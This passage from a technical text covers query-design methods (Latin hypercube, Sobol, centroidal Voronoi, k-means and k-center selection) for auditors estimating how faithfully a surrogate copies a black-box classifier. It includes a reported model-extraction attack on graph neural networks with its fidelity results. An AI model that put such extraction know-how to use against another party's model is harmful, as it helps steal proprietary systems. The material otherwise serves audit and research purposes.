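These figures are all for estimating a volume, which is a different task from learning a boundary. In the axis-parallel example, suppose the outsider already knows that only income matters. The boundary must lie between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one. That gap averages about 0.020 with 100 random queries and about 0.012 with 100 Latin hypercube queries. Slicing therefore narrows the gap by only about 40%, while it makes the volume estimate about nine times as accurate. The volume estimate benefits more because errors in different parts of the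 range cancel, whereas the estimate of the boundary's position depends only on the two queries next to it.

An auditor needs volumes to calculate fidelity, which, for inputs drawn uniformly from the cube, is one minus the volume where the surrogate and the target disagree. Owen (1992), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Latin Hypercube Sampling*, proved that Latin hypercube estimates are approximately normal when n is large. This result is the usual basis for putting a margin of error on a fidelity estimate.

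### Sobol queries

Latin hypercubes balance slices of one feature at a time. Sobol designs also balance boxes formed by several features, and they do it with a fixed sequence instead of random draws. *A Scrambled Method of Moments* sets out the digital construction, which uses a list of binary fractions called direction numbers for each feature. *A Scrambled Method of Moments* (2019) notes that users can choose the initial ones, so many different Sobol sequences exist. To find query number i, counting from 0:

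1. Write i in binary.
2. For each digit that is 1, starting from the right, take the direction number in the same position on the feature's list.
3. Add those numbers in binary without carrying, so that 1 + 1 gives 0.

A common choice of direction numbers, in binary, is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 for the first feature, income, and 0.1, 0.11, 0.101 for the second, savings. Query 6 is 110 in binary. Its second and third digits from the right are 1, so it uses the second and third numbers on each list. For income, the XOR of 0.01 and 0.001 is 0.011, which is 3/8. For savings, the XOR of 0.11 and 0.101 is also 0.011. The first eight queries are as follows.

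| i | Binary | Income | Savings | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | approve |
| 2 | 010 | 0.25 | 0.75 | approve |
| 3 | 011 | 0.75 | 0.25 | approve |
| 4 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.625 | refuse |
| 5 | 101 | 0.625 | 0.125 | refuse |
| 6 | 110 | 0.375 | 0.375 | refuse |
| 7 | 111 | 0.875 | 0.875 | approve |

If the square is divided into eight equal vertical strips, each strip contains one of the eight Sobol queries. The same is true of eight horizontal strips, eight boxes measuring 1/4 by 1/2, and eight measuring 1/2 by 1/4, for a total of 32 boxes. With 16 queries, the total rises to 80 (Owen, 2020, *On dropping the first Sobol' point*). A Sobol design whose size is a power of two has one query in each strip for every feature, as a Latin hypercube does.

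In general, among the first 2ᵐ points, every box whose sides come from repeatedly halving the ranges of the features and whose volume is 2ᵗ⁻ᵐ contains exactly 2ᵗ points. The number t grows with the number of features. For two features it is 0, the best possible value, and for ten the standard value is 23. With ten features, this guarantee is therefore useful only when the design has more than 2²³, or 8.4 million, points. Owen notes that published values of t can be pessimistic, and pairs of features may be much better balanced than all ten together. Owen's tests use direction numbers designed to improve balance in pairs.

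Generating Sobol points takes hardly longer than generating random numbers. Adding queries is also easy, as long as the auditor doubles the total each time. The first 512 points and the next 512 are each balanced, and together they form a balanced design of 1,024. An auditor can therefore train a surrogate at 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 queries without discarding any.

Sample sizes between powers of two are less satisfactory for estimating averages, in which every point counts equally. Owen warns that 1,000 Sobol points may well be less accurate than 512. This warning is less compelling for training a surrogate, which can learn from each label wherever the query point lies. An outsider with a budget of 1,000 queries would have little reason to discard 488 answers to keep the design balanced.

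### Scrambling, skipping and thinning

Among the eight points above, three of the bank's four approvals lie exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If the bank approved only applicants with a total above 1, all three would become refusals, and the approved share of the sample would drop from 1/2 to 1/8 even though the region's area would be the same. Sobol points can land exactly on a boundary like this because their coordinates are simple fractions, as are many of the thresholds that people write into rules.

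For a design of fixed size, adding 1/(2n) to every coordinate fixes this problem. The eight points move by 1/16, none of them lies on the line, and the design stays balanced. Scrambling is a more general remedy. For income, a coin toss determines whether to swap the lower and upper halves of the range, along with the points in them. A separate toss for each half then determines whether to swap its two quarters, and so on for smaller intervals. The same procedure applies to savings, with new tosses. Each swap maps balanced boxes onto balanced boxes, so every box still contains the required number of points. Each query on its own is now equally likely to fall anywhere in the square.

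Estimates from scrambled points are therefore right on average. The bound that Owen reports implies that, for two features, their variance is at most twice that of random sampling for any function. Scrambling also improves accuracy for smooth functions. Owen (1997), in *Scrambled net variance for integrals of smooth functions*, found that errors shrink roughly as n⁻³ᐟ², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with n⁻¹ for unscrambled points.

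The auditor can also measure the error by comparing estimates from independent scrambles, but each scramble needs its own queries. Splitting 1,024 queries into four scrambles of 256 gives an error estimate but loses the finer balance of a single set of 1,024. In 2025, Owen described this conflict between being accurate and knowing how accurate one is.

People often skip the first point, (0, 0), because it becomes an applicant with no income and no savings, and mapping the features through a normal distribution turns both values into minus infinity. But if the auditor replaces it with the ninth point, (0.0625, 0.9375), the box with income below 0.25 and savings below 0.5 is left empty, and the box directly above it has two queries.

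One misplaced query in eight probably matters little for learning a boundary, but it can greatly increase the error in an average. Replacing one point changes an average by on the order of 1/n, which is much more than the n⁻³ᐟ² error that a scrambled design can reach on a smooth function. Owen tested this on a ten-input formula for the weight of an aeroplane wing. The error shrank at a rate of almost exactly n⁻¹ without the first point and was clearly smaller with it. Scrambling moves the first point away from the corner, so there is no need to skip it.

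Thinning (keeping every kth point) can be worse. The even-numbered queries in the table have incomes of 0, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.375, and no even-numbered query reaches 0.5 however long the sequence runs. If an auditor trained the surrogate on the even-numbered queries and tested it on the odd-numbered ones, the training set would contain only the poorer half of applicants and the test set only the richer half. The same split would be harmless with uniform random queries. Some software lists the points in a different order, which changes the pattern that thinning leaves but doesn't make thinning safe.

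Deleting impossible applicants after generating the points also breaks the balance.

### Discrepancy and the Koksma–Hlawka bound

Discrepancy measures how evenly the queries cover the unit square. A box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at (a₁, a₂) has area a₁a₂. The star discrepancy, D*, is the largest absolute difference, over all such boxes, between the share of queries inside the box and its area. A wider definition allows boxes anywhere in the square.

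In the Sobol example, the box with sides of 0.5 contains two of the eight queries and a quarter of the area, so the difference is zero. The worst box, with sides just over 0.75, contains seven of the eight queries but only 56 per cent of the area, a difference of 0.31. The queries are too close to the origin because each sits at the lower left corner of its cell. Adding 1/16 to every coordinate reduces D* to 0.21.

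For random points, D* falls roughly as 1/√n. For the first n points of a Sobol sequence, it falls at least as fast as (log n)ᵈ/n. Owen (2021) gives a slightly better rate, (log n)ᵈ⁻¹/n, for point sets built for one particular size. With two features and 1,024 points, (log n)ᵈ⁻¹/n is 0.007, while 1/√n is 0.031. With ten features, (log n)ᵈ⁻¹/n is about 36,000, which is useless as a bound because D* is a difference between two shares and can't exceed 1. The formula leaves out a constant and describes a worst case, so real Sobol points are far better than this, but the theoretical guarantee still becomes much weaker as features are added.

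The Koksma–Hlawka inequality turns discrepancy into a limit on error:

|average of f over the queries − true average of f| ≤ D* · V(f).

V(f) is the Hardy–Krause variation, which measures how much f moves up and down. The error must be small if the points are evenly spread and V(f) is small. With one feature, V(f) is the sum of all the rises and falls of f as that feature goes from 0 to 1. If f is a single threshold on income, it rises once, from 0 to 1, so V(f) = 1 and the bound still works despite the jump.

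With two features, the definition divides the square into a grid. Each cell contributes the absolute difference between the sum of f at its lower left and upper right corners and the sum of f at the other two. The result is the largest total that any grid can produce, plus the ordinary variation of f along the top and right-hand edges of the square.

If the bank has a threshold on income alone, every cell gives zero, because even a cell that straddles the threshold has two 0s on its left and two 1s on its right, and they cancel. Only the top edge contributes, and V = 1. If the bank approves applicants only inside a rectangle in the middle of the square, V = 4, one for each corner of the rectangle.

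The slanted rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, by contrast, has infinite V, so the inequality gives no finite bound on the error. On a grid of k × k cells, the k cells along the diagonal each have a 0 at the lower left and 1s at the other three corners, which gives −1. The k − 1 cells just below them each have a single 1, at the upper right, which gives +1. The absolute values add up to 2k − 1, which is 19 for a 10 × 10 grid and 1,999 for a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, and grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

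*On functions of bounded variation* (Aistleitner, Pausinger and colleagues, 2015) calls this a severe drawback and gives the ball and the tilted box as further examples of shapes with infinite variation. The bound can apply to a decision tree that tests one feature at a time, because such a tree divides the cube into boxes aligned with the axes. It fails for a logistic regression with nonzero weights on two features, because the model's boundary is a slanted line.

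Even where V is finite, the bound is hard to use. An outsider can't calculate V for a model they haven't seen. Owen's book reports tests in which the bound overstated the error by tens of orders of magnitude.

### The rate that survives a jump

An infinite bound doesn't mean an infinite error. Sobol estimates still converge to the right volume for any ordinary boundary, but more slowly than for a smooth function. He and Wang (2015), in *On the Convergence Rate of Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo for Discontinuous Functions*, proved that with scrambled points the typical error shrinks at least about as fast as

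n^(−1/2 − 1/(4d − 2)).

The boundary must have a finite surface area, which rules out fractal boundaries but few practical classifiers. The next table shows how much the error shrinks under these rates when the number of queries rises a hundredfold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Design and function | Exponent of n | Error divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Random, any boundary | −0.50 | 10 |
| Scrambled Sobol, slanted boundary, 2 features | −0.67 | 22 |
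| Scrambled Sobol, slanted boundary, 5 features | −0.56 | 13 |
| Scrambled Sobol, slanted boundary, 10 features | −0.53 | 11 |
| Scrambled Sobol, smooth function | −1.50 | 1,000 |

The advantage falls because the boundary passes through a larger share of the boxes when there are more features. If the unit square is cut into 32 × 32 boxes with one query in each, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 passes through the interior of only 32 of the 1,024 boxes. Each of the other 992 has a single label throughout, so it makes no difference where in the box the query falls. With ten features, halving every range also gives 1,024 boxes, but the equivalent boundary, on which the ten features add up to 5, passes through 1,022 of them, so nearly every query carries the same uncertainty as a random one.

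The error can still fall quickly for a model with many features if its decisions depend on few of them. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary* (He, 2017) explains that d in the exponent can be replaced by the number of axes to which the boundary is not parallel. A loan model with ten features that uses only income and savings therefore has the same rate as a model with two features. If every part of the boundary is parallel to the axes, as in a decision tree, the rate improves to almost n⁻¹.

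The way the auditor maps the points to features affects the shape of the boundary. Mapping each feature through its own quantiles turns a threshold on savings into a threshold on u₂, so the boundary remains parallel to an axis. If the auditor instead draws savings from the quantiles among people with the same income, the threshold becomes a curve that depends on both u₁ and u₂. The queries then look more like real applicants, but the boundary no longer has the shape that suits Sobol points best.

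In finance, where functions often have jumps, specialists sometimes smooth a function by averaging over one input analytically before sampling the others. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (2017) studies this approach, which requires a formula for the function. An outsider who sees only labels doesn't have one. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024) presents a method that needs less knowledge. It builds low-discrepancy sets from ordinary random samples of the input distribution, and its error bound uses a smaller measure of variation. Someone with many realistic records but no usable quantiles could in principle apply it, though its guarantees are again about averages.

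The rates also leave out gains that don't grow with n. For the rule that adds up ten equally weighted features, slicing alone removes nearly two thirds of the variance at any large n. Sobol points also have the slicing property when n is a power of two, so they should keep much of that gain even where their rate is hardly better than random sampling's.

Point sets designed to be evenly distributed may not be even in the high dimensions of images. Owen notes that some are not especially even until they contain on the order of d² points, where d is the number of dimensions. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, d² is more than 600,000. A Latin hypercube has no such minimum. With 500 queries, it places one in each of 500 slices of every pixel's range, although the resulting images would look like noise.

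## Generating centroidal Voronoi queries in a box or from existing data

Centroidal Voronoi designs place queries so that the distance from a point in the region to its nearest query is small on average, whereas Latin hypercube and Sobol designs control how many queries fall in each slice or box. The same method can pick queries from a pool of existing records, so it can be used for images, text and graphs, where almost none of the raw inputs in a box are realistic.

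### Cells, centroids and the mean squared distance

The Voronoi cell of a query is the set of points closer to it than to any other query, and the cell's centroid is the average position of those points. In a centroidal Voronoi design, every query is at the centroid of its own cell, whereas most random queries are some distance from theirs.

These designs come from trying to minimize the mean squared distance from a place in the region to its nearest query. In a unit cube this is

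E = Σᵢ ∫_Vᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖² dx,

where zᵢ is query i and Vᵢ is its cell. Du, Faber and Gunzburger (1999), in *Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, prove that E can be at its minimum only if the design is centroidal. For fixed queries, E is smallest when each place belongs to its nearest query. For fixed cells, the best position for each query is the centroid, because the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them.

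However, a centroidal design doesn't always minimize E. Queries at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) split the unit square into left and right halves, with E = 0.104. Queries at (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3) split it along a diagonal and are also centroidal, but E is 0.111, and tilting the dividing line slightly would reduce E.

Suppose an outsider uses each pair to copy the bank's rule, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, with a surrogate that gives every applicant the label of the nearest query. The left-and-right pair gives a fidelity of 75 per cent, and the diagonal pair gives 100 per cent because its dividing line happens to be the bank's decision boundary. A lower E doesn't guarantee a better copy, because E depends only on the region and the queries.

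### Lloyd's algorithm

The usual way to find a centroidal design is Lloyd's algorithm. Computing exact cells is hard with more than two or three features, so the version that Kamath describes uses a dense cloud of random points to stand in for the region:

1. Place n starting queries, for example at random.
2. Scatter a cloud of many more points over the region.
3. Assign each cloud point to its nearest query.
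4. Move each query to the mean of the cloud points assigned to it.
5. Repeat from step 2 or 3 until the queries hardly move.

This procedure takes computing time but doesn't query the target model. If the cloud stays the same, neither the assignment nor the move can increase the mean squared distance from its points to their assigned centers.

The algorithm is easy to check on one feature. Suppose two queries start at 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoint between them is 0.2, so their cells run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, and the queries move to 0.1 and 0.6. The midpoint is now 0.35, which moves them to 0.175 and 0.675. The next positions are 0.2125 and 0.7125, and they converge on 0.25 and 0.75. In general, n queries on one feature settle at

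(2i − 1)/(2n), for i = 1, …, n,

which are the middles of n equal slices. With 100 queries, a threshold on that feature then lies in a gap of 0.01, slightly narrower than the average gap with Latin hypercube queries.

Convergence can be slow. For two queries, the remaining error halves at each step, but Du and colleagues show that for large n, the slowest-shrinking part of the error falls by a fraction of only about π²/(4n²) per step. With 100 queries on one feature, that part would take more than 9,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its size. In practice, the queries look evenly spaced long before then. Kamath generated 100 queries on two features and found that going from 100 to 200 steps made less difference than using a larger cloud. Clouds of 1,000 points left the spacing irregular, while clouds of 50,000 produced orderly rows along the edges.

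The cloud can have any shape, so the auditor can leave out impossible applicants, and the queries will spread over the rest. But if the region has a hollow in it, a cell can bend around the hollow, and the cell's centroid may then be an impossible applicant.

### The pull towards the centre

The outermost queries sit inside the edge of the box, because the centroid of a cell can't be on its border. With one feature scaled to [0, 1] and n queries, their distance to the edge is 1/(2n), or 0.005 for 100 queries. With many features the distance is much larger, because a modest number of queries can finely divide only a few features. Each cell then stretches across most of the box on the remaining features, so its centroid is near 0.5 on those.

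The best centroidal Voronoi design for two queries in a unit box with d features puts them at 0.25 and 0.75 on one feature and at 0.5 on all the others. Cutting the box in half across a single feature reduces E from d/12 to d/12 − 1/16, and no slanted cut reduces it further. With ten features, both queries are 0.25 from the centre, while a random point in the box is typically about 0.9 from it. Both queries have the same values on the other nine features, so the two answers give no information about how the target model responds to those features.

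Adding queries extends a centroidal design toward the edges of the feature space only slowly. One such design for ten features has 1,024 queries, one for each combination of 0.25 and 0.75 across the features. All of them fit in a central box that contains 1/1,024 of the volume. If the bank refused everyone with an income below 0.2, this design would not reveal it, because none of its queries has an income below 0.25.

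In the same example, values also bunch together on single features, since the 1,024 queries use only two incomes. *Comparison of pure and "Latinized" centroidal Voronoi tessellation* (Romero, Burkardt and colleagues, 2006) gives a milder case, in which 25 queries in a 5 × 5 grid test only five values of each feature. If the bank approves everyone with an income of at least 0.305, those queries show only that the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.5. Testing 25 incomes, one at the middle of each of 25 equal slices, would place it between 0.30 and 0.34.

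Real centroidal designs on two features are less regular than a grid, but their values still cluster in bands.

### Latinized designs

Saka, Gunzburger and Burkardt (2007), in *Latinized, Improved LHS, and CVT Point Sets in Hypercubes*, fix the bunching by turning a finished design into a Latin hypercube. For each feature in turn, they rank the n queries by their value on that feature and move the query with rank i into the i-th of n equal slices of its range, leaving the query's other values unchanged.

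Consider the 2 × 2 grid of queries

(0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75).

The two lowest incomes are tied, as are the two highest, so the ranking has to break the ties arbitrarily. One result, with each value in the middle of its slice, is

(0.125, 0.375), (0.375, 0.875), (0.625, 0.125), (0.875, 0.625).

The queries now cover four incomes and four savings levels instead of two of each, and the closest queries are 0.56 apart. Breaking the ties differently can put two queries only 0.35 apart, closer than the 0.5 in the original grid. An auditor can try several ways of breaking ties and keep the one that leaves the closest queries farthest apart.

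Latinizing also counteracts the pull towards the centre, because the first and last slices of every feature must each contain a query. The two queries that differed on only one of ten features would now differ on all ten.

Saka and colleagues measured the fill distance and star discrepancy of 100-point designs. They included Halton points, a low-discrepancy sequence similar in purpose to Sobol's, but not Sobol points.

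| Design | Fill distance, 2 features | Discrepancy, 2 features | Fill distance, 7 features | Discrepancy, 7 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroidal | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.718 | 0.870 |
| Latinized centroidal | 0.104 | 0.027 | 0.817 | 0.250 |
| Latin hypercube | 0.165 | 0.061 | 0.908 | 0.228 |
| Halton | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.956 | 0.248 |

The centroidal designs have the smallest gaps, although they minimize an average distance, which doesn't guarantee a small largest distance. Their advantage shrinks as features are added. Their fill distance is less than half that of the Latin hypercube on two features, but only 21 per cent smaller on seven. With 1,000 points on seven features, it is 11 per cent smaller.

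The discrepancy of 0.870 is consistent with the points being pulled towards the centre. A box from 0 to 0.75 on each of seven features has 13 per cent of the volume, so a design that lies entirely inside it has a discrepancy of at least 0.87. Latinizing reduces the discrepancy to 0.250, about the same as for an ordinary Latin hypercube, and keeps roughly half of the centroidal design's advantage in fill distance. It probably loses some of the even spacing because, when many values on a feature are nearly equal, their ranking is close to arbitrary.

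Saka and colleagues also tried joining opposite edges of the box, so that a cell reaching one edge continues at the other. This removes the pull towards the centre. With seven features, it reduced the discrepancy of 100 points to 0.222 without Latinizing, but the fill distance rose to 0.964, the largest of any design they tested. They ran few tests and warn that the seven-feature measurements are less accurate.

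Romero and colleagues compared estimates from 100-point designs after mapping two features through the quantiles of a normal distribution. For the average of a smooth function, the Latinized design had a mean error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0024 for the plain centroidal design and 0.0074 for random points. They also estimated the share of inputs on which the function exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what a classifier's labels measure. When the true share was 45 per cent, the Latinized design was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, the plain centroidal design by 1.1 and the Latin hypercube by 0.4. Each design was run only three times, and with 100 points, a single point crossing the threshold changes an estimate by one percentage point, so the order could easily be different in another test.

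### Changing the budget or the start

A centroidal design is hard to extend. On one feature, the best two queries are at 0.25 and 0.75, and the best three are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so the two designs share no points. An auditor who has already sent the first two can't move them, and adding a third at 0.5 gives a mean squared distance 41 per cent larger than the best three would. An auditor who plans to measure fidelity at 100, 200 and 400 queries needs either three separate designs, totalling 700 queries, or one design that becomes less evenly spaced as it grows.

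The result also depends on where Lloyd's algorithm starts. Sixty-four queries in an 8 × 8 grid are already centroidal, and so are 64 queries in a single row with savings fixed at 0.5, so the algorithm would not change either arrangement. But neither is stable. When Du and colleagues moved the points of the 8 × 8 grid slightly, it became a pattern of mostly hexagonal cells within 120 steps. When there are many queries, a hexagonal pattern has a mean squared distance about 4 per cent lower than a square grid.

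The choice among ordinary starting points seems to make little difference with two features. Romero and colleagues started from three different Latin hypercubes and got three similarly even designs. But with seven features, Saka and colleagues found some results very sensitive to the starting point. The remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the design with the lowest E, which again takes no queries.

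### From a box to a pool

If the cloud consists of real records instead of random points, Lloyd's algorithm becomes k-means, a standard method for sorting data into k clusters. The auditor sets k equal to the query budget and sends one query per cluster. A cluster's centroid is an average of records and may not be a usable input. For example, the average of 50 photographs is a blur. The auditor therefore usually sends the record nearest the centroid.

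Distances between raw inputs also measure similarity poorly for images or text. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. The auditor can instead pass every record through an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and run k-means on the embeddings. A good encoder gives similar inputs embeddings that are close together. The auditor can use their own encoder, so choosing the queries still requires nothing from the target model.

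K-means places more queries where records are common, but less than in proportion to their number. Du and colleagues show that with one feature and many queries, the width of a cell varies as the inverse cube root of the density of the data. Where applicants are eight times as common, the queries are therefore only twice as close together, whereas random selection would make them eight times as close.

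In an image compression example, Du and colleagues chose eight shades of grey to represent a picture with a large, nearly uniform background. Random selection picked seven shades from the background's narrow range, while the centroidal method picked two and left six for the rest of the picture. An auditor using the centroidal method would similarly send fewer queries about near-identical applicants and more about unusual ones. This shift weakens as the number of features grows. If every cell contributes equally to E, as Du and colleagues expect from an unproved conjecture, then with ten features, a region where the data is eight times as dense gets queries 5.7 times as dense.

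K-means queries are typical members of their clusters, so their labels often apply to many nearby records. They are less informative when the decision boundary runs through the middle of a cluster, because records on the two sides have different labels and the query returns only one.

### K-center selection

K-center selection chooses records from the pool as queries to minimize the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any record in the pool to its nearest query. K-means instead minimizes the mean squared distance.

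Suppose a pool of 100 applicants has 50 with an income of 0.2, 49 with an income of 0.4 and one with an income of 1, and we can query two of them. K-means groups the richest applicant with the 49, which gives that cluster a mean of 0.412, and queries the incomes in the pool closest to the two cluster means, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest gap between an applicant and the nearest query is then 0.6. K-center queries the richest applicant and one of the others, which reduces the largest gap to 0.2 but uses one of the two queries on 1 per cent of the pool. If the bank's threshold is 0.3, only the k-means queries reveal that the two large groups get different decisions.

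Finding the best k-center selection is hard, so people usually use a greedy rule that starts with any record and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The largest gap it leaves between a record and its nearest query is at most twice the smallest possible. If that gap is g, then the n queries and the record farthest from them are all at least g apart. In any other selection of n records, two of these n + 1 records must share a nearest query, and at least one of the two is g/2 or more away from it.

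The greedy rule adds each query without moving the earlier ones, so an auditor can stop at any number of queries or add more later, which k-means doesn't allow.

### K-means queries against graph neural networks

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, tested k-means selection directly on model extraction. A graph neural network can classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from each node's features and those of its neighbours. The attacker has a pool of unlabelled nodes from the same data set as the target's training data, doesn't know the target's architecture, and sees only the labels the target returns.

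The attacker first obtains an encoder without sending any queries. For models meant to handle new nodes, Podhajski and colleagues used a network with random, untrained weights, which gives useful embeddings because it mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. For three citation networks, where the whole graph is known in advance, they trained the encoder on the attacker's unlabelled nodes. They then ran k-means with one cluster per query, queried the target model with the node nearest each centroid, and trained a small classifier on the embeddings and the returned labels.

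They compared this with random nodes from the same pool, using the same encoder, so the difference comes from selection alone. Fidelity after 100 queries to one kind of target was as follows:

| Data set | Random selection | K-means selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 77.0% | 82.7% | 5.7 |
| CS | 74.5% | 79.2% | 4.7 |
| Physics | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 |
| Photo | 87.8% | 89.8% | 2.0 |
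| WikiCS | 71.4% | 73.6% | 2.2 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The gain on Physics is much larger than the variation between runs, but those on Photo and WikiCS could be due to chance. K-means also stayed ahead on all five data sets, by 1.1 to 8.3 points, when the target returned a wrong label 10 per cent of the time.

The encoder sometimes mattered more than how the nodes were selected. On Reddit, a surrogate trained from scratch on 100 random nodes reached a fidelity of 47.0 per cent. Using the untrained encoder added 30 points, and selecting nodes with k-means added another 5.7. On Physics, training from scratch on random nodes reached 91.1 per cent, 1.6 points below the k-means attack.

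Podhajski and colleagues report 91 per cent accuracy on Physics with 100 queries, while the best earlier attack needed about 5,000. Little of that saving seems to come from query placement, since random selection with their encoder reached 86.0 per cent with the same number of queries. An earlier attack reached 90.6 per cent with 100 random queries when they gave it the same surrogate architecture, although it also received embeddings from the target.

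They also compared k-means with other selection rules. Herding picks nodes whose average stays close to the pool's average. Margin and entropy selection favour nodes whose predicted class is uncertain. The next table gives fidelity for each rule, with random selection added from the main experiment.

| Selection rule | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Herding | 87.8% | 76.8% |
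| Random | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Margin | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| Greedy k-center | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| Farthest-first | 77.2% | 55.0% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Greedy k-center and farthest-first are essentially the same rule, and both did much worse than random selection, probably because they used their queries on outliers, as in the example of the rich applicant. Podhajski and colleagues did not test this explanation. K-center did better on Cora, one of the citation networks, with a fidelity of 62.4 per cent, while random selection reached about 57 per cent there in their ten-query experiments. A small fill distance therefore does not guarantee a good copy when the pool has outliers and fidelity weights every record equally.

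Podhajski and colleagues varied the budget from 10 to 500 queries on the larger data sets and from 5 to 50 on the citation networks. They reported that the advantage of k-means grows as the budget shrinks. With ten queries to a second kind of target, k-means raised fidelity on Cora from 56.3 to 69.6 per cent for one surrogate architecture. The gains for two other architectures were 4 and 5 points, with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points between runs, so it is uncertain how large the advantage is at very small budgets.

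Missed classes probably explain part of the pattern. In 100 repetitions on CS, k-means selection found more classes than random selection did when the budget was small, and both found all of them when it was large. Ten random picks usually miss a class that makes up 2 per cent of a pool, while 500 almost never do. K-means can find such a class sooner if its members form a separate cluster, but it loses that advantage once random selection also finds every class.

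## Predicting boundary error from the number of queries and features

A small fill distance did not help k-center selection against graph networks, probably because of outliers in the pool. It is more useful when the auditor wants to copy a model evenly across a box, because it bounds a simple surrogate's error. The bound also shows how fast the number of queries must grow with the number of features.

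### The band around the decision boundary

Take a surrogate that gives every input the label of its nearest query, and suppose it gets some applicant wrong. The nearest query is at most the fill distance h away, and the target model gives it a different label from the applicant's. The straight line between the two must therefore cross the decision boundary, which puts the applicant within h of the boundary too. So every error lies in a band that reaches a distance h on either side of the boundary, and for small h the error is at most about

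2hS,

where S is the area of the boundary, or its length if there are only two features.

Suppose an outsider puts 100 queries at the centres of a 10 × 10 grid. The corners of each cell are h = 0.071 from its centre, and the bank's diagonal has length √2, so the band covers 19 per cent of the square. The actual error is 5 per cent, because the diagonal cuts ten cells in half and the surrogate approves all of each one, as the query at its centre just qualifies. If the bank's threshold were 1.05 instead of 1, the line would run midway between two diagonal rows of queries and the error would fall to 2.4 per cent. In both cases the ceiling is several times the actual error, but it shrinks at the same rate as the error when the grid gets finer.

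The argument holds only for surrogates that copy the label of the nearest query. Other surrogates could fit every query and still make mistakes far from the boundary.

### What each extra feature costs

A grid with k positions for each of d features takes n = kᵈ queries. The places farthest from any query are the corners of the cells, so

h = √d/(2k) = (√d/2) · n^(−1/d).

For h = 0.1 this gives n = (5√d)ᵈ, which is 50 queries for two features and about a trillion for ten. (With whole numbers of positions the counts are a little higher, such as 8 × 8 = 64 for two features.)

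No design can avoid this growth. If every point in the box is within h of a query, then balls of radius h around the queries cover the box. Each ball has volume Vhᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so any design needs at least 1/(Vhᵈ) queries.

Random queries need more than the grid because they leave some unusually large holes. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, proved that for large n their average fill distance in a unit box approaches

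(2^(d−1) · ln n / (d · V · n))^(1/d).

The table applies all three formulas to a fill distance of 0.1. The values in the random column are rough because their formula is exact only in the limit.

| Features | Grid | Random queries | Fewest possible with any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 160 | 32 |
| 5 | 175,000 | 830,000 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 980 billion | 6 trillion | 3.9 billion |

Even a fill distance of 0.1 allows a large error. If the bank adds up equally weighted features and puts its threshold in the middle, S is about 1.4 in all three rows, so the upper bound on the error is roughly 27 per cent. Halving that bound takes 2ᵈ times as many queries, which is 4 times as many for two features and 1,024 times for ten.

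The relevant d is the number of directions in which the inputs actually vary. Reznikov and Saff also studied random points on smooth closed surfaces, where the exponent depends on the dimension of the surface, not the surrounding space. If two underlying quantities determined all ten features, the fill distance among realistic applicants would shrink about as fast as with two features. This helps explain why it is possible to copy an image classifier with hundreds of pixels per input, as long as the queries are realistic.

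### Fill distance for each design

With n queries and d ≥ 2 features, the fill distance (the size of the largest hole between queries) shrinks at the same rate for Latin hypercubes as for random queries, (ln n / n)^(1/d). Suzuki (2026) proved this in *Separation properties of scrambled digital nets and related random point sets* for ordinary Latin hypercubes, which are not optimized for a good arrangement. A Latin hypercube puts one query in each slice of a feature's range, which can leave small cubes empty. Suzuki also shows that placing one random query in each cell of a grid avoids this and removes the logarithm.

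Sobol designs also reach the best possible rate, n^(−1/d), for any number of features, as *Exact ℓ∞-separation radius of Sobol' sequences in dimension 2* (2025) notes. The constant in front of that rate can be enormous. Suzuki quotes a bound for 2ᵐ points, in which the distance between two places is their largest difference on any single feature:

h ≤ 2^(−⌊(m − t)/d⌋).

With ten features and the standard t of 23, the bound first drops below 1 at m = 33, or 8.6 billion queries. It then equals 1/2, which a single query in the middle of the box also achieves. Real Sobol points do much better than the bound, but the theorem provides no guarantee for an auditor with ten features and a few thousand queries.

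Scrambling keeps the rate but can put two queries very close together. Suzuki's results also show that, under the nested coin-toss method, the smallest distance between two queries shrinks at least as fast as n^(−3/(2d)), whereas well-separated points would keep it near n^(−1/d). A near-duplicate wastes a query but does not leave a large gap elsewhere.

### Average error depends on average distance

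Fill distance measures only the largest gap between queries, and the decision boundary probably doesn't pass through that gap. The average distance from an input to its nearest query better predicts the share of inputs that a surrogate gets wrong, because a boundary with a random position and direction separates an input from its nearest query with a probability proportional to the distance between them.

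Reitzner, Spodarev and Zaporozhets (2011), in *Set Reconstruction by Voronoi cells*, worked out the average error of the nearest-label surrogate for randomly scattered points. With n points per unit of volume, it approaches

c · S · n^(−1/d),

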